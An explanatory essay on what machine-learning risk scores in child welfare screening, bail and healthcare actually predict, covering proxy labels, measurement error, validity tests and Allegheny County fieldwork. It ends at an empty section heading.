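# What a machine-learning score predicts, what its users think it means, and whether explanations close the gap

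## What a risk score predicts and what its user wants to know

A risk score is a number or category that sums up how likely some future event is in a particular case. Judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, hospitals and insurers use them to pick patients for extra care, and child welfare agencies use them to sort reports of suspected abuse. Many of these scores now come from machine learning, in which a program searches thousands of past cases for patterns that preceded the event, then looks for the same patterns in a new case. The event must therefore be one that somebody recorded. The person reading the score usually cares about something broader that no database contains, such as whether a child is safe, how ill a patient is, or how dangerous a defendant would be if released. Because the recorded event differs from what users want to know, people misread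 scores, and sometimes read them correctly but still get little from them.

When a teacher, a police officer or a relative reports a family to a child welfare hotline in Colorado, a team of social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or not ("screen out"). In some counties the team also sees a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the child's removal from home within two years. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how a research center in Auckland built the version for one county outside Denver. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a closely related score in another Colorado county.

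### From old records to a number on a screen

The Douglas County developers began with state records of referrals (reports to the hotline) from greater Denver and Larimer County between January 2015 and September 2016. They put these in a table with one row per child per referral, so a report naming three siblings became three rows. The table had 221,519 rows. Most of each row is facts the authorities already had when the call came in: the ages of the people involved, earlier referrals and placements, use of public benefits, and open court cases. Each row also has a label, which is the outcome that the records later showed. Here the label is whether the child was removed within two years.

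The label determines what the model can predict, which is called the *prediction target*. The target consists of an event (removal), the people it concerns (children on a referral) and a time window (two years).

The developers then dropped every predictor related to race, which left 460, and fitted a model to about 70 percent of the rows, keeping the rest to test it on. They chose a form of logistic regression. This multiplies each fact x by a weight w, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

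P(removal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training finds weights that make this probability high for rows where removal followed and low for rows where it did not. In tests by Vaithianathan and colleagues, a more complex method predicted better, but they preferred the regression because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

For a new child, the model returns a probability, say 0.14. The developers ranked all the predicted probabilities and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, and they centered the tool on these groups rather than on the probabilities. The lowest 5 percent of referrals receive a 1 and the highest 5 percent a 20. A referral that names several children receives the highest of their scores. The *score* is whatever number or category the user sees, which is a band in this tool but may be a probability or an exact rank in other products.

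### What the number leaves open

Someone who sees a score of 17 knows that it is high and not much else. Vaithianathan and colleagues tried four targets before settling on one. Two were removal within 12 or 24 months if the agency screens the report in, and the other two were a new referral within 12 or 24 months if it screens the report out. Any of the four could have produced a score from 1 to 20, and users could not have told from the score which outcome it predicted. An earlier tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used one number for two events. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), staff saw the higher of two kinds of score, one for placement outside the home if the agency investigated and one for re-referral if it did not, so a 15 could stand for either.

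The number also belongs to one child, the highest-scoring on the referral, who need not be the child the caller was worried about. And two years is a long window. It takes in removal next week and removal after 23 months, perhaps over an incident that has not happened yet when the team meets. A team with a fresh allegation in front of it may well be thinking about tonight. (The Douglas County tool could not have helped with tonight in any case, because the state matched its records overnight and no score existed until the day after the call.)

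The decision that a prediction assumes is harder to spot. The final Douglas County target was "removal or placement within 24 months if screened in", which assumes the investigation that the team is still debating. The summary at the front of the same document omits this condition. But as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, a screener needs to know the risk to the child if the agency takes no further action. Old records don't directly show that risk, because an investigation can itself affect whether a child is removed. It may bring a family services that make removal unnecessary. Removal also depends on an investigation, so a child whose report the team screened out can enter foster care only if a later report is screened in.

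*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that keeps these quantities apart. X stands for the facts of a case and Y for the event. Y(1) is the outcome if the agency acts, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not.

- P(Y | X) is the risk under whatever mixture of decisions past workers happened to make.
- P(Y(0) | X) is the risk if the agency leaves the family alone.
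- P(Y(1) | X) is the risk if it acts.

A model fit to all past cases, regardless of what the agency did in each, estimates the first of these. Its predictions can become inaccurate when the agency's practices change, even if families stay the same.

### Why a band is not a probability

A band places a child relative to other children, so its meaning depends on who the others are. In an invented example, two counties each receive reports on 1,000 children. Each county ranks its own children by predicted probability and divides the ranking into 20 bands of 50.

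| Score | Children in each county | Removals in county A | Removals in county B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| 11–15 | 250 | 10 (4%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| 16–19 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 6 (3%) |
| 20 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 3 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The ranking works equally well in both counties, with the top band holding 5 percent of the children and a quarter of the removals. But of the 50 children who score 20 in each county, 35 in county A and 47 in county B stay at home throughout the two years. A worker who reads "20 out of 20" as near certainty of removal is badly wrong in A and much further off in B, and nothing on the screen would show the difference.

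The real figures follow the same pattern. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the predicted likelihood of removal was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The likelihood therefore rises more than twice as much over the last five steps of the scale as over the first fourteen. Even at a score of 20, the prediction implies that slightly more than half of the children will stay at home.

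Unlike the invented counties, Douglas County uses cut-offs based on greater Denver as a whole. Douglas families typically have lower risk than others in the region, so low scores are more common there. A score of 20 still corresponds to a probability in the region's top 5 percent, but probably fewer than 5 percent of Douglas children receive one. Local cut-offs therefore keep a score's rank the same in every county but let the probability vary, while regional cut-offs do the reverse.

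Percentages have part of the same problem, because each one refers to some set of cases, its *reference class*. The model in the trial county learned from roughly 500,000 child-referrals across Colorado between 2010 and 2014, while the trial ran from late 2020 to early 2022. The percentage on the screen therefore reflected a pattern among children reported roughly six to twelve years earlier.

### The thing the user cares about

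Coston and colleagues suggest that people planning a predictive tool consider what they would ask an oracle who knew the future. In their example, a hotline screener would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Harm in that sense is a *construct*, the broader thing the user cares about, which nobody can observe directly. Removal is a *proxy*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its makers intended.

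The proxy can miss harm or falsely indicate it. A child may suffer for years without anyone reporting it, and removal depends on what investigators and courts decide as well as on what happens at home. The developers knew this, and Vaithianathan and colleagues call removal a proxy for a broader set of bad outcomes. Grimon and Mills defend foster care placement on practical grounds, as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files, despite the discretion involved. They also found that children in the trial's control group with higher scores had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so removal does carry information about harm.

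This kind of compromise seems to be common. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. Validity was one of five criteria they tried to satisfy, along with simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. Some switched to a different target when the first proved too hard to predict. Liu and colleagues note that widely used healthcare tools predict a patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need, because costs are easy to get from billing records and the tools' makers assume that costs rise and fall with need.

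### Unclear targets and unhelpful targets

Users can have two problems with a prediction target, and each calls for a different remedy. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists both among seven usability challenges.

A target is *unclear* when the user does not know, or misreads, what the score predicts. Official wording can cause this. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes its model as estimating the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The county's undated public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". That phrase names the construct (harm) instead of the target (court-ordered removal), so a reader could mistake a low score for a forecast of safety.

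An explanation can in principle clarify an unclear target by stating the event, the time window, the assumed decision and how often the event followed. But people may not use this information. In the Colorado trial, the screen displayed the percentage in a corner, but Grimon and Mills report that workers seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score. These workers knew what the tool predicted, so they may just have been using the score as shorthand.

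A target is *unhelpful* when it does not bear on the user's decision, even if the user understands it perfectly. The Colorado trial tool did not take the current allegation into account. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and so has little to raise the score. Conversely, a child with a long history may score high although the current report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect, in which case the team should not investigate. An explanation of the score will not help the team tell which of these cases it has.

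A better proxy would not always help either. Suppose a model predicts serious injury itself, with perfect accuracy, for two types of family (the numbers are again invented). In the first type, the risk is 20 percent without an investigation and 19 percent with one. In the second, it is 10 percent without and 3 percent with. If a team has time for only one visit and follows the risk score, it will choose the first type, where 100 visits would prevent one injury, compared with seven in the second. The team needed to know how much an investigation would reduce the risk, P(Y(0) | X) − P(Y(1) | X), but the score gave only the first term. The remedy is to train a model on a different target or to get the missing information elsewhere.

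Whether risk alone is the wrong quantity depends on what the agency is trying to do and what else the user knows. Liu and colleagues allow that an institution may have good reasons to put the people at greatest risk first, even where help achieves less for them. In the Colorado trial, children whose teams could consult the score had fewer maltreatment-related hospitalizations afterwards. Grimon and Mills suggest, as one possible explanation, that workers combined the predicted risk with their own judgment of who would benefit from a visit. A risk score can help inform such a judgment even if it would be useless as the only basis for a decision.

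### Explaining the target and explaining the inputs

The word "explanation" has two meanings that people easily confuse. An *explanation of the inputs* lists the facts of the case that raised or lowered the score. For example, two referrals in the past year might have raised it, and the absence of earlier placements might have lowered it. An *explanation of the target* gives the outcome that the score predicts and how often that outcome followed in past cases with the same score. For a score of 15 in the trial county, this explanation might be that about 14 in 100 children with that score enter foster care within two years.

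A tool can show users what its score predicts without explaining why a case received that score, or the reverse. Workers in the trial knew in general terms what went into the model and could see the likelihood of removal, but according to Grimon and Mills they received no explicit explanation of why a particular child scored high or low. Another tool might list ten risk factors and never mention removal. Its users would learn a good deal about the case, but not which event the score predicts, over what period, or what decision the prediction assumes.

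Such a list can also deepen the confusion. A fact that "raised the score" raised the predicted chance of removal. Earlier contact with the agency, for instance, might raise that chance because it is associated with real danger, or because the agency keeps a closer watch on families it already knows. A worker who thinks the score measures danger will also read every item on the list as a sign of danger.

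## How researchers define and detect a gap between proxy and goal

An agency can check a score that predicts removals against its own removal records, but nobody has a list of the children who were in danger. Researchers therefore have to assess the gap between proxy and goal indirectly, by reasoning about how the records came to exist or by comparing the score with outcomes other than the one it predicts.

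### Two models where there seems to be one

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome decision-makers care about, Y*, from the proxy in the records, Y. At a child-welfare hotline, Y* might be whether a child is in danger, and Y might be whether the child enters foster care within two years. X again stands for the facts in the file, Z for information the decision-maker has but the model doesn't, such as a caller's tone of voice, and D for the decision.

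On this account developers build two models, though they usually notice only one. A *measurement model* estimates the goal from whatever the records hold:

Ŷ* = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y)

The hat marks an estimate. Z_r is information that developers have while building the tool but that the tool will lack in use, such as a defendant's race where the law keeps it out of predictions. A *prediction model* then estimates Ŷ* from the facts available in a new case:

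Ŷ = F_p(X)

Anyone who trains a model to predict a database column is using the simplest measurement model, Ŷ* = Y, which assumes that the column and the goal are the same thing. Few developers write this assumption down. Guerdan and colleagues found the same assumption in five published methods for combining human and machine judgment.

Researchers can test the prediction model on held-out records, as in Douglas County, because those records contain the outcome it predicts. But they cannot test the measurement model this way, since the records do not contain Y*.

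Two hypothetical counties have identical databases of 1,000 referred children, 105 of whom were removed to foster care. In the first county, 95 of the 105 were in danger, and 5 other children were in danger but stayed at home. In the second, only 60 of the 105 were in danger, and 40 endangered children stayed at home. Developers training a model to predict removal would get the same model in both counties, with the same accuracy on held-out rows. Yet removal is a good measure of danger in the first county and a poor one in the second. More data would not help, because it would contain the same mistakes in the same proportions.

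### How past decisions shape the label

Evidence about the measurement model has to come from knowing how outcomes are recorded. Guerdan and colleagues describe five ways the recording process can make the proxy, Y, differ systematically from the goal, Y*.

*Outcome measurement error* is a simple mismatch between the proxy and the goal, as when a company uses managers' reviews to measure job performance. It can arise in any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome. They can affect programs that inform bail, lending or child welfare decisions, but not a program that estimates the calories in a meal, because its estimate does not change the meal.

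*Intervention effects* occur when past decisions changed the outcomes that a model learns from. Suppose a college tutors the 100 students its staff worry about most, and tutoring cuts the number who fail from 80 to 20. A model trained on the exam results learns that students like these have a 20 percent risk of failing. If the college then uses the model to assign tutors, it will pass over the students whom tutoring helps most. According to Guerdan and colleagues, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and co-authors, 2020) showed this pattern, in which models of observed outcomes underestimated the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help.

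Tutors, like hotline screeners, need to know the risk if they do nothing. Someone deciding whether to grant a loan or bail needs to know the risk if they grant it.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. A lender sees defaults only on loans it made, and a court sees re-arrests before trial only among defendants it released. The foster care label from the last section has the same defect.

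*Selection bias* arises when the decisions that determined whose outcomes were recorded were not random. If judges detained nearly everyone with three earlier convictions, the few they released are a small and possibly unusual sample from which to predict the rest. An accuracy check on the same records can miss this. Coston and colleagues describe a study by Kallus and Zhou of New York police stops, in which error rates could be equal across groups among the people officers had stopped and still differ considerably among all city residents.

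If the file contains everything that influenced past decisions, statisticians can often correct the resulting error by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in the data. *Confounding* occurs when the file leaves out something that influenced those decisions. Suppose 200 families have identical files. In 100 of the calls the caller sounds frightened, so screeners investigate all 100 families, and 40 children enter foster care. In the other 100 the caller sounds calm, and the screeners take no action. A model trained on the investigated cases will put the risk at 40 percent for any family with this file, even when the caller is calm and the true figure might be 5 percent. Reweighting can't correct this, because the files of the two groups are identical.

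A hotline can have all five problems at once, and they compound, but they need different remedies. Better statistical methods can correct some of the bias from past decisions if the records are detailed enough. Outcome measurement error would remain even if the agency had investigated every family in the county.

### A perfect predictor of the wrong outcome

Researchers can isolate that remaining error with the *oracle test*, in which they imagine an oracle that predicts the chosen proxy perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. This oracle is more limited than the one in the last section, which would answer any question a screener asked. Since its predictions could not be better, any remaining concerns must be about the choice of outcome or the use of the score. Guerdan and colleagues credit the test to Chouldechova and co-authors, who applied it to child welfare screening in 2018.

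In the second county, 100 of the 1,000 referred children are in danger. Courts later remove 60 of them and 45 of the other 900. A perfect predictor of removal would flag those 105 children, of whom 60 (57 percent) are in danger. It would not flag the 40 endangered children who stay at home.

A second invented tool also flags 105 children, but it picks up more of the signs of danger and fewer of the signs of a coming court order.

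| | Perfect predictor of removal | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 105 | 105 |
| Flagged children whom courts later remove | 105 (100%) | 65 (62%) |
| Flagged children who are in danger | 60 (57%) | 80 (76%) |
| Endangered children without a flag | 40 | 20 |

The second tool finds 20 more of the children the agency is looking for. But the agency's records contain only the first two rows of this table, and the perfect predictor is much more accurate on those rows. A developer who chose between the tools by their accuracy would therefore pick the worse one.

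The example works because it uses an invented number of endangered children. A real agency does not know that number, so it cannot use the test to measure the gap. The test can still direct attention to questions that people in the field can partly answer, such as which endangered children courts tend to leave at home, and why. It can also raise concerns unrelated to measurement. For example, Guerdan and colleagues cite Green and Chen's argument that a judge deciding bail with a perfect forecast of crime would still have to weigh it against the defendant's liberty.

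### When errors in the label distort the ranking

A label can be wrong about many individuals and still put people in the right order. Let p be the chance that a child with a given file is in danger. In the example, 60 percent of endangered children enter foster care, and so do 5 percent of the rest. If those two rates are the same whatever is in the file, the chance of removal is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.55p

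This rises whenever p rises, so a model that predicts removal well will rank children by danger. A family with a 50 percent chance of danger gets a removal probability of 32.5 percent, and a family with a 10 percent chance gets 10.5 percent. The order is right, while a worker who reads the first figure as the chance of danger is well off the mark. (The perfect predictor did badly because it could distinguish the endangered children whom courts would remove from those they would not. Under constant rates, the file holds no hint of that.)

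The ranking goes wrong when the error rates depend on the features recorded about each person. Guerdan and colleagues call this feature-dependent error, or group-dependent error when the feature is a group such as race or gender. Suppose 1,000 released defendants live in each of two neighborhoods, and 200 in each commit a new offense. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and arrest 60 percent of its offenders, but they arrest only 30 percent in the second. The records then show 120 re-arrests in the first neighborhood and 60 in the second. A model that can use the address, or anything correlated with it, will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky. Its predictions will also match held-out records, because those come from the same police force.

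Criminal justice researchers have long suspected that arrest records reflect offending more accurately for some racial groups than for others. Coston and colleagues point to a large body of work showing racial disparities in arrests even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato and co-authors study race and the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes, and question whether arrest can stand for offense at all when its validity may differ by race. If it does differ, a "risk of re-offending" score that predicts re-arrest means different things for defendants of different races, and a general warning that arrests are imperfect would not tell a judge whether to adjust the score up or down.

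An auditor who cannot observe unreported offenses can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much label error would overturn a conclusion. In the two neighborhoods, re-arrests are twice as high in the first as in the second. If police were at most 1.5 times as likely to arrest an offender in the first neighborhood, offending there must be at least a third higher (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), so part of the difference is real. If they might have been twice as likely, offending may not differ at all. In an earlier paper, Fogliato and co-authors developed a sensitivity analysis to find how much label error would invalidate a claim about a model's fairness.

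Healthcare costs, a common stand-in for medical need, provide the best-known case. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a tool that predicted patients' costs in order to choose people with complex conditions for extra, coordinated care. According to the summary in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme et al., 2021), Black patients in the United States often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A model trained on cost can therefore place healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. As an invented example, if two equally ill patients cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year, a program that admits everyone predicted to cost more than $9,000 would take only one of them, even if both predictions were correct.

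This audit could compare a cost score with other signs of need because health systems record information about illness as well as bills. Most work on arrests lacks a similar check because police records don't include offenses that police never discover.

### When several outcomes agree

Guerdan and colleagues use the term *outcome cross-validation* for training a model on one recorded outcome, then testing how well its scores predict other outcomes that experts consider reasonable signs of the same goal. In child welfare, these outcomes might include a finding that the allegation was true, an offer of services to the family, a new report, placement in foster care, and a hospital stay.

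If the score does well on all of them, the agency has a reason to keep its proxy. There is some evidence of this kind for using removal as a proxy in Allegheny County. In a study cited by Coston and colleagues, Vaithianathan and co-authors found that the county's removal score also identified children with a heightened risk of later emergency visits or hospital stays for injury, and concluded that placement in foster care was a reasonable proxy for harm. The hospital results from the Colorado trial also support this conclusion.

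There are also practical arguments for keeping removal as the proxy. Allegheny County's reasons resembled those of Grimon and Mills. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county thought that such a serious step was less subject to noise and the habits of individual workers. An agency that gives up one proxy also has to adopt another, which has its own faults. New hotline reports, or re-referrals, can be observed for every family, whether or not anyone investigated the previous report. But people can report a family in which nothing is wrong, and Coston and colleagues note that families of color and families with little money are more likely to be reported again regardless of the true risk. An agency that replaced removal, which misses some children, with re-referral could end up with a label that reflects neighbors' suspicions.

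How much weight to give agreement between outcomes depends on where the outcomes come from. An investigator's finding, an offer of services and a placement all follow from one agency's investigation. If the agency watches some families more closely than others, those families may score high on all three, and the outcomes will agree because of the closer watching. Coston and colleagues repeat a warning from measurement research that a comparison variable can share the limitations of the measure under study. Hospital records are better evidence because a doctor treats a broken arm whether or not a screener opened a case. However, they cover only part of what the agency means by danger, since a neglected child may never need a hospital.

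### Where the outcomes disagree, and the experts do not

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 46,544 Allegheny County referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its tool, with more than 800 facts about each. They trained one model to predict placement within 730 days and another to predict whether the screener had sent an investigator. Among the cases the county had investigated, they took those each model scored highest and counted how many had led to placement, to services, or to a finding that the allegation was true.

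The placement model was much better at finding placements, but the model of screeners' decisions was substantially better at finding the families who received services and the allegations that investigators confirmed. Screeners had evidently been looking for something that the placement label left out. This makes sense because an agency can often reduce a risk without removing the child. If it investigated only the cases likely to end in removal, it would miss families it could have helped, and people would come to associate its visits with family separation.

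Because screeners make mistakes, De-Arteaga and colleagues train on their decisions only in cases where screeners would probably all have agreed. The records show one screener per call, so they find these cases by training a model to predict the decisions and keeping those to which it assigns a probability above 95 percent or below 5 percent. A confident prediction might still reflect the habits of one person who works every weekend. They therefore calculate how the prediction would shift if each screener's past decisions counted slightly more, and drop cases in which one or two people have most of the influence. The screener's decision then replaces the recorded outcome as the label in the remaining cases, while all other cases keep placement as the label.

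A model trained on the mixed labels found more of the families who needed services and more of the confirmed allegations than the placement model did, and it still predicted placement well. The method also supplies labels for cases that selective labels leave out. If screeners always turn away a certain kind of call, no investigation shows what would have happened, but their agreement is some evidence that the risk was low.

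Agreement among experts is evidence only if it reflects knowledge, and De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated what happens when it does not. They took vital signs from real emergency department records and invented a rule for which patients needed priority. This meant they knew Y*, whether each patient needed priority, which is usually unknown. Then they invented 20 experts with various failings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who needs priority above a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

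| Simulated experts | Model trained on the recorded outcome | Model trained on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong in the same way about one type of patient, right about the rest | 0.796 | 0.860 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still works when experts make a good deal of error or when only some of them share a prejudice. When all of them share it, the model learns it and does far worse than if the developers had left the experts out. An agency could not tell from real records which of these situations it is in. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the old and new models select people from each group and treating a large change as a warning, though a change could equally mean that the new labels have corrected an old bias.

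The Allegheny result also needs some caution, because services and confirmed allegations reflect judgments by the county's own child welfare staff. Screeners may predict them well because they recognize danger, or because people in one agency think alike. Either way, placement did not capture everything the agency was trying to do.

### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

The opposite check is whether a score predicts something it should not. A depression questionnaire that identifies anxious people just as well as depressed people does not isolate depression, so it lacks what psychologists call *discriminant validity*. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for predictive models. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and an impermissible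 one, such as race or gender. A model passes if it predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

"Better" here means a lower loss. One common loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The test has four steps.

1. Using a separate set of cases, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome. One conversion might turn a score of 0.7 into a 60 percent chance of good grades, and another might turn it into a 95 percent chance that the applicant is white.
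2. Compute the loss on every outcome for every person in the evaluation data.
3. Rank the losses within each person and average the rank of the impermissible outcome. With only one permissible outcome, use the difference between the two losses instead.
4. Work out how likely so favorable a result would be if the model predicted the impermissible outcome at least as well as the others. Declare a pass only if that probability is small.

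The test therefore requires evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the thing it is not supposed to predict. Passing provides that evidence, but failing is inconclusive because it can also result from having too few cases.

Coston tried this on law school records, with a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was harder to predict than all three permissible outcomes for 46 percent of students and easier than all three for only 2 percent. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was easier to predict than all three for 91 percent. Coston also tested two models trained with a method meant to remove information about a sensitive trait, which was gender for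 one model and race for the other. Only the gender model passed.

The race result is less clear than it seems because 93 percent of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about any student could give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and have an average loss of about 0.25. Giving everyone a 50 percent chance of above-median grades would produce an average loss of 0.69. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep such differences in frequency from distorting the comparison, but an outcome shared by most students is still easier to guess, so a model could fail for race without containing any information about it.

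There is independent reason to worry about the original model. Its AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and a model cannot raise its AUC by always guessing the majority group. The model trained to remove race failed the same test, but its failure is harder to interpret because the training had removed much of the connection between its scores and race. The correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original model.

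Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, on data from Broward County, Florida. The test used re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, with many reservations. It did not show that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. It also narrowly failed to show this for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The same difficulty affects the result for age, because even among the top-scoring quarter of defendants only 31 percent were under 25, so guessing "not under 25" is usually right. Still, the AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, which is not reassuring for a score that courts consult about dangerousness.

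Even if the model had passed this test, re-arrest could still be a poor measure of crime, as Coston acknowledges. The test checks only whether a model predicts re-arrest better than it predicts other recorded outcomes, such as race or age, and doesn't compare re-arrest with actual crime.

All of these methods also leave out how the person reading the score interprets it. The Allegheny referrals date from before any screener there had seen a score, and the discriminant validity test needs only a file of scores and outcomes. Two screeners in the invented county could interpret the same low removal score differently. One knows that 43 percent of the flagged children are not in danger and that 40 endangered children have no flag, so she gives a low score little weight when the caller describes something alarming. The other takes the low score to mean that the child is safe. An audit of the county's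 records would produce the same figures for both. Experiments could in principle distinguish the two screeners, but most of those that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed treat the proxy as if it were the goal.

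## What fieldwork found about how practitioners read scores

Researchers can learn what a screener takes a low score to mean only by asking her or watching her work. A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University did both in July 2021, at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, and published two papers the next year. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff used the county's score from day to day. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions staff made with those the score alone would have produced. Both papers report on the same nine call screeners and four supervisors, whom the group met over two visits, and quote some of the same remarks, so their interviews count as one body of evidence.

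The group spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing staff, and asked them to explain their reasoning aloud as they worked. They watched screeners take 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. In total, they saw the score used in about 21 decisions. The rest of the evidence is workers' accounts of their own practice.

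### What the Allegheny score predicts, and why

Hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. According to Cheng and colleagues, the designers saw problems with predicting re-referral, one of the first version's two outcomes, and dropped it from the second version, which came into use in November 2018. By the time of the visits, the score predicted only placement within two years.

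The screen also labels scores of 1 to 9 as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high. For the highest-risk reports, staff see a different display with an instruction to investigate ("mandatory screen-in"). In the first version, this display appeared when a child's placement score was 18 or more. Only a supervisor can override the instruction, and must record the reasons. The second version added a corresponding message that makes screening out the default. A worker may therefore see an instruction as well as a forecast, and can follow the instruction without forming an opinion about the forecast.

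Kawakami and colleagues explain that the developers chose the two-year horizon to nudge staff, who concentrate on a child's safety in the near term, to consider longer-term risk as well. This choice is defensible because a screener can ask the caller about a recent bruise, but she cannot in a few minutes weigh hundreds of old records about everyone named in the report. A prediction of immediate danger might add little to her own judgment, whereas a forecast drawn from those records gives her information she cannot easily see. When staff resisted, the county's leadership tended to blame a lack of trust. A deputy director said in a 2018 interview that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk", and that getting them to trust the score would take time.

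### Who misread the target and who objected to it

Neither paper quotes a worker who plainly misreads what the score predicts. The closest example is a supervisor's worry that screeners might take the score as a measure of "risk" without noticing that this kind of risk need not involve immediate danger. The screeners' own comments give this worry little support. One complained that "the risk of removal within two years" sometimes did not feel relevant to the decision at hand, correctly naming both the event and the time window.

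Hotline staff also distinguish "safety", which refers to present danger, from "risk", the chance of later harm, and this may protect them from part of the confusion. One screener gave the example of a dirty home, which is a risk but not an impending danger. A worker who reads a "high risk" message this way will get the time horizon roughly right. She may still get the event wrong by thinking the score predicts future maltreatment, when it predicts placement. It is unclear from the interviews how many workers made this mistake.

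There is much better evidence that some workers understood the target and objected to it. Four screeners and one supervisor said that placement was a poor stand-in for abuse or neglect. Two said that children often enter foster care for other reasons, such as when a teenager in conflict with a parent refuses to go home. A screener and a supervisor said that placement is the wrong response for many families where there are real concerns. Another screener said that the county's involvement increases the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". In effect, this screener had noticed that the prediction assumes the investigation under discussion will take place.

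Workers also objected to the two-year prediction window. While reviewing reports, one screener looked for signs that a child felt unsafe, was often home alone or was in contact with a child molester. The screener said that staff ask callers whether there is food in the fridge and whether the children have sheets on their beds. Cheng and colleagues point out that a child with no food would starve well within two years. But staff also ask about parents' drinking and mental health, which bear on the next two years as much as on the child's immediate safety. Screeners and developers therefore have more common ground than these complaints suggest.

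The objections to re-referral are harder to interpret. Five screeners and two supervisors said that a second report does not necessarily indicate danger, since it may concern something new. Some added that callers misuse the hotline, as when feuding separated parents report each other. But the tool had stopped predicting new reports more than two and a half years before the visits. The workers may have been commenting on the old version, because the researchers had shown them statistics from 2016 to 2018. Or some of them may not have known about the change, in which case they misunderstood what the tool predicted. Cheng and colleagues do not say which explanation is correct.

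Other workers accepted long-term prediction but did not know what to do with it. Suppose a caller reports that a 15-year-old keeps missing school, nothing suggests danger, and the score is 14. A screener may understand exactly what the score predicts and still not know whether someone should visit this week, and a clearer label would not help them decide. Kawakami and colleagues conclude that even when a prediction target complements workers' judgment in theory, staff need to understand in detail how to combine the two.

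A sample of thirteen people from one office cannot show how common any of these positions is, and the papers do not report how many of them could have said what a score of 16 predicts. Interviews may also make misreading look rarer than it is, because only workers who know about the two-year window can complain about it, and those who misread the target have no reason to bring it up.

### When a worker calls a score too high

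Workers often described a score as too high or too low, which can mean two things. One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from including the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. If the screener was right, the forecast itself was based on misleading records.

One supervisor cited high scores for teenagers whose only reported problem was truancy, which the supervisor did not think put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. These scores may still have been accurate, because they predict placement in foster care, while the supervisor was judging them as measures of danger. A truant teenager with a long history in public programs could be quite likely to enter foster care, especially if, as one screener believed, most placements result from conflict at home rather than abuse.

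In another such case the researchers observed, a judge had told the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had several earlier reports and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, so the screener predicted a high score, and the tool returned a 20. The screener still wanted to screen the report out, because investigating the family would not help while the child was in custody. Cheng and colleagues say the tool over-scored this report, but the screener's reason would have applied whatever the child's true chance of placement. The tool's target, placement, was unhelpful for this decision, and explaining it to the screener would not have changed that.

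### What workers believed about the inputs

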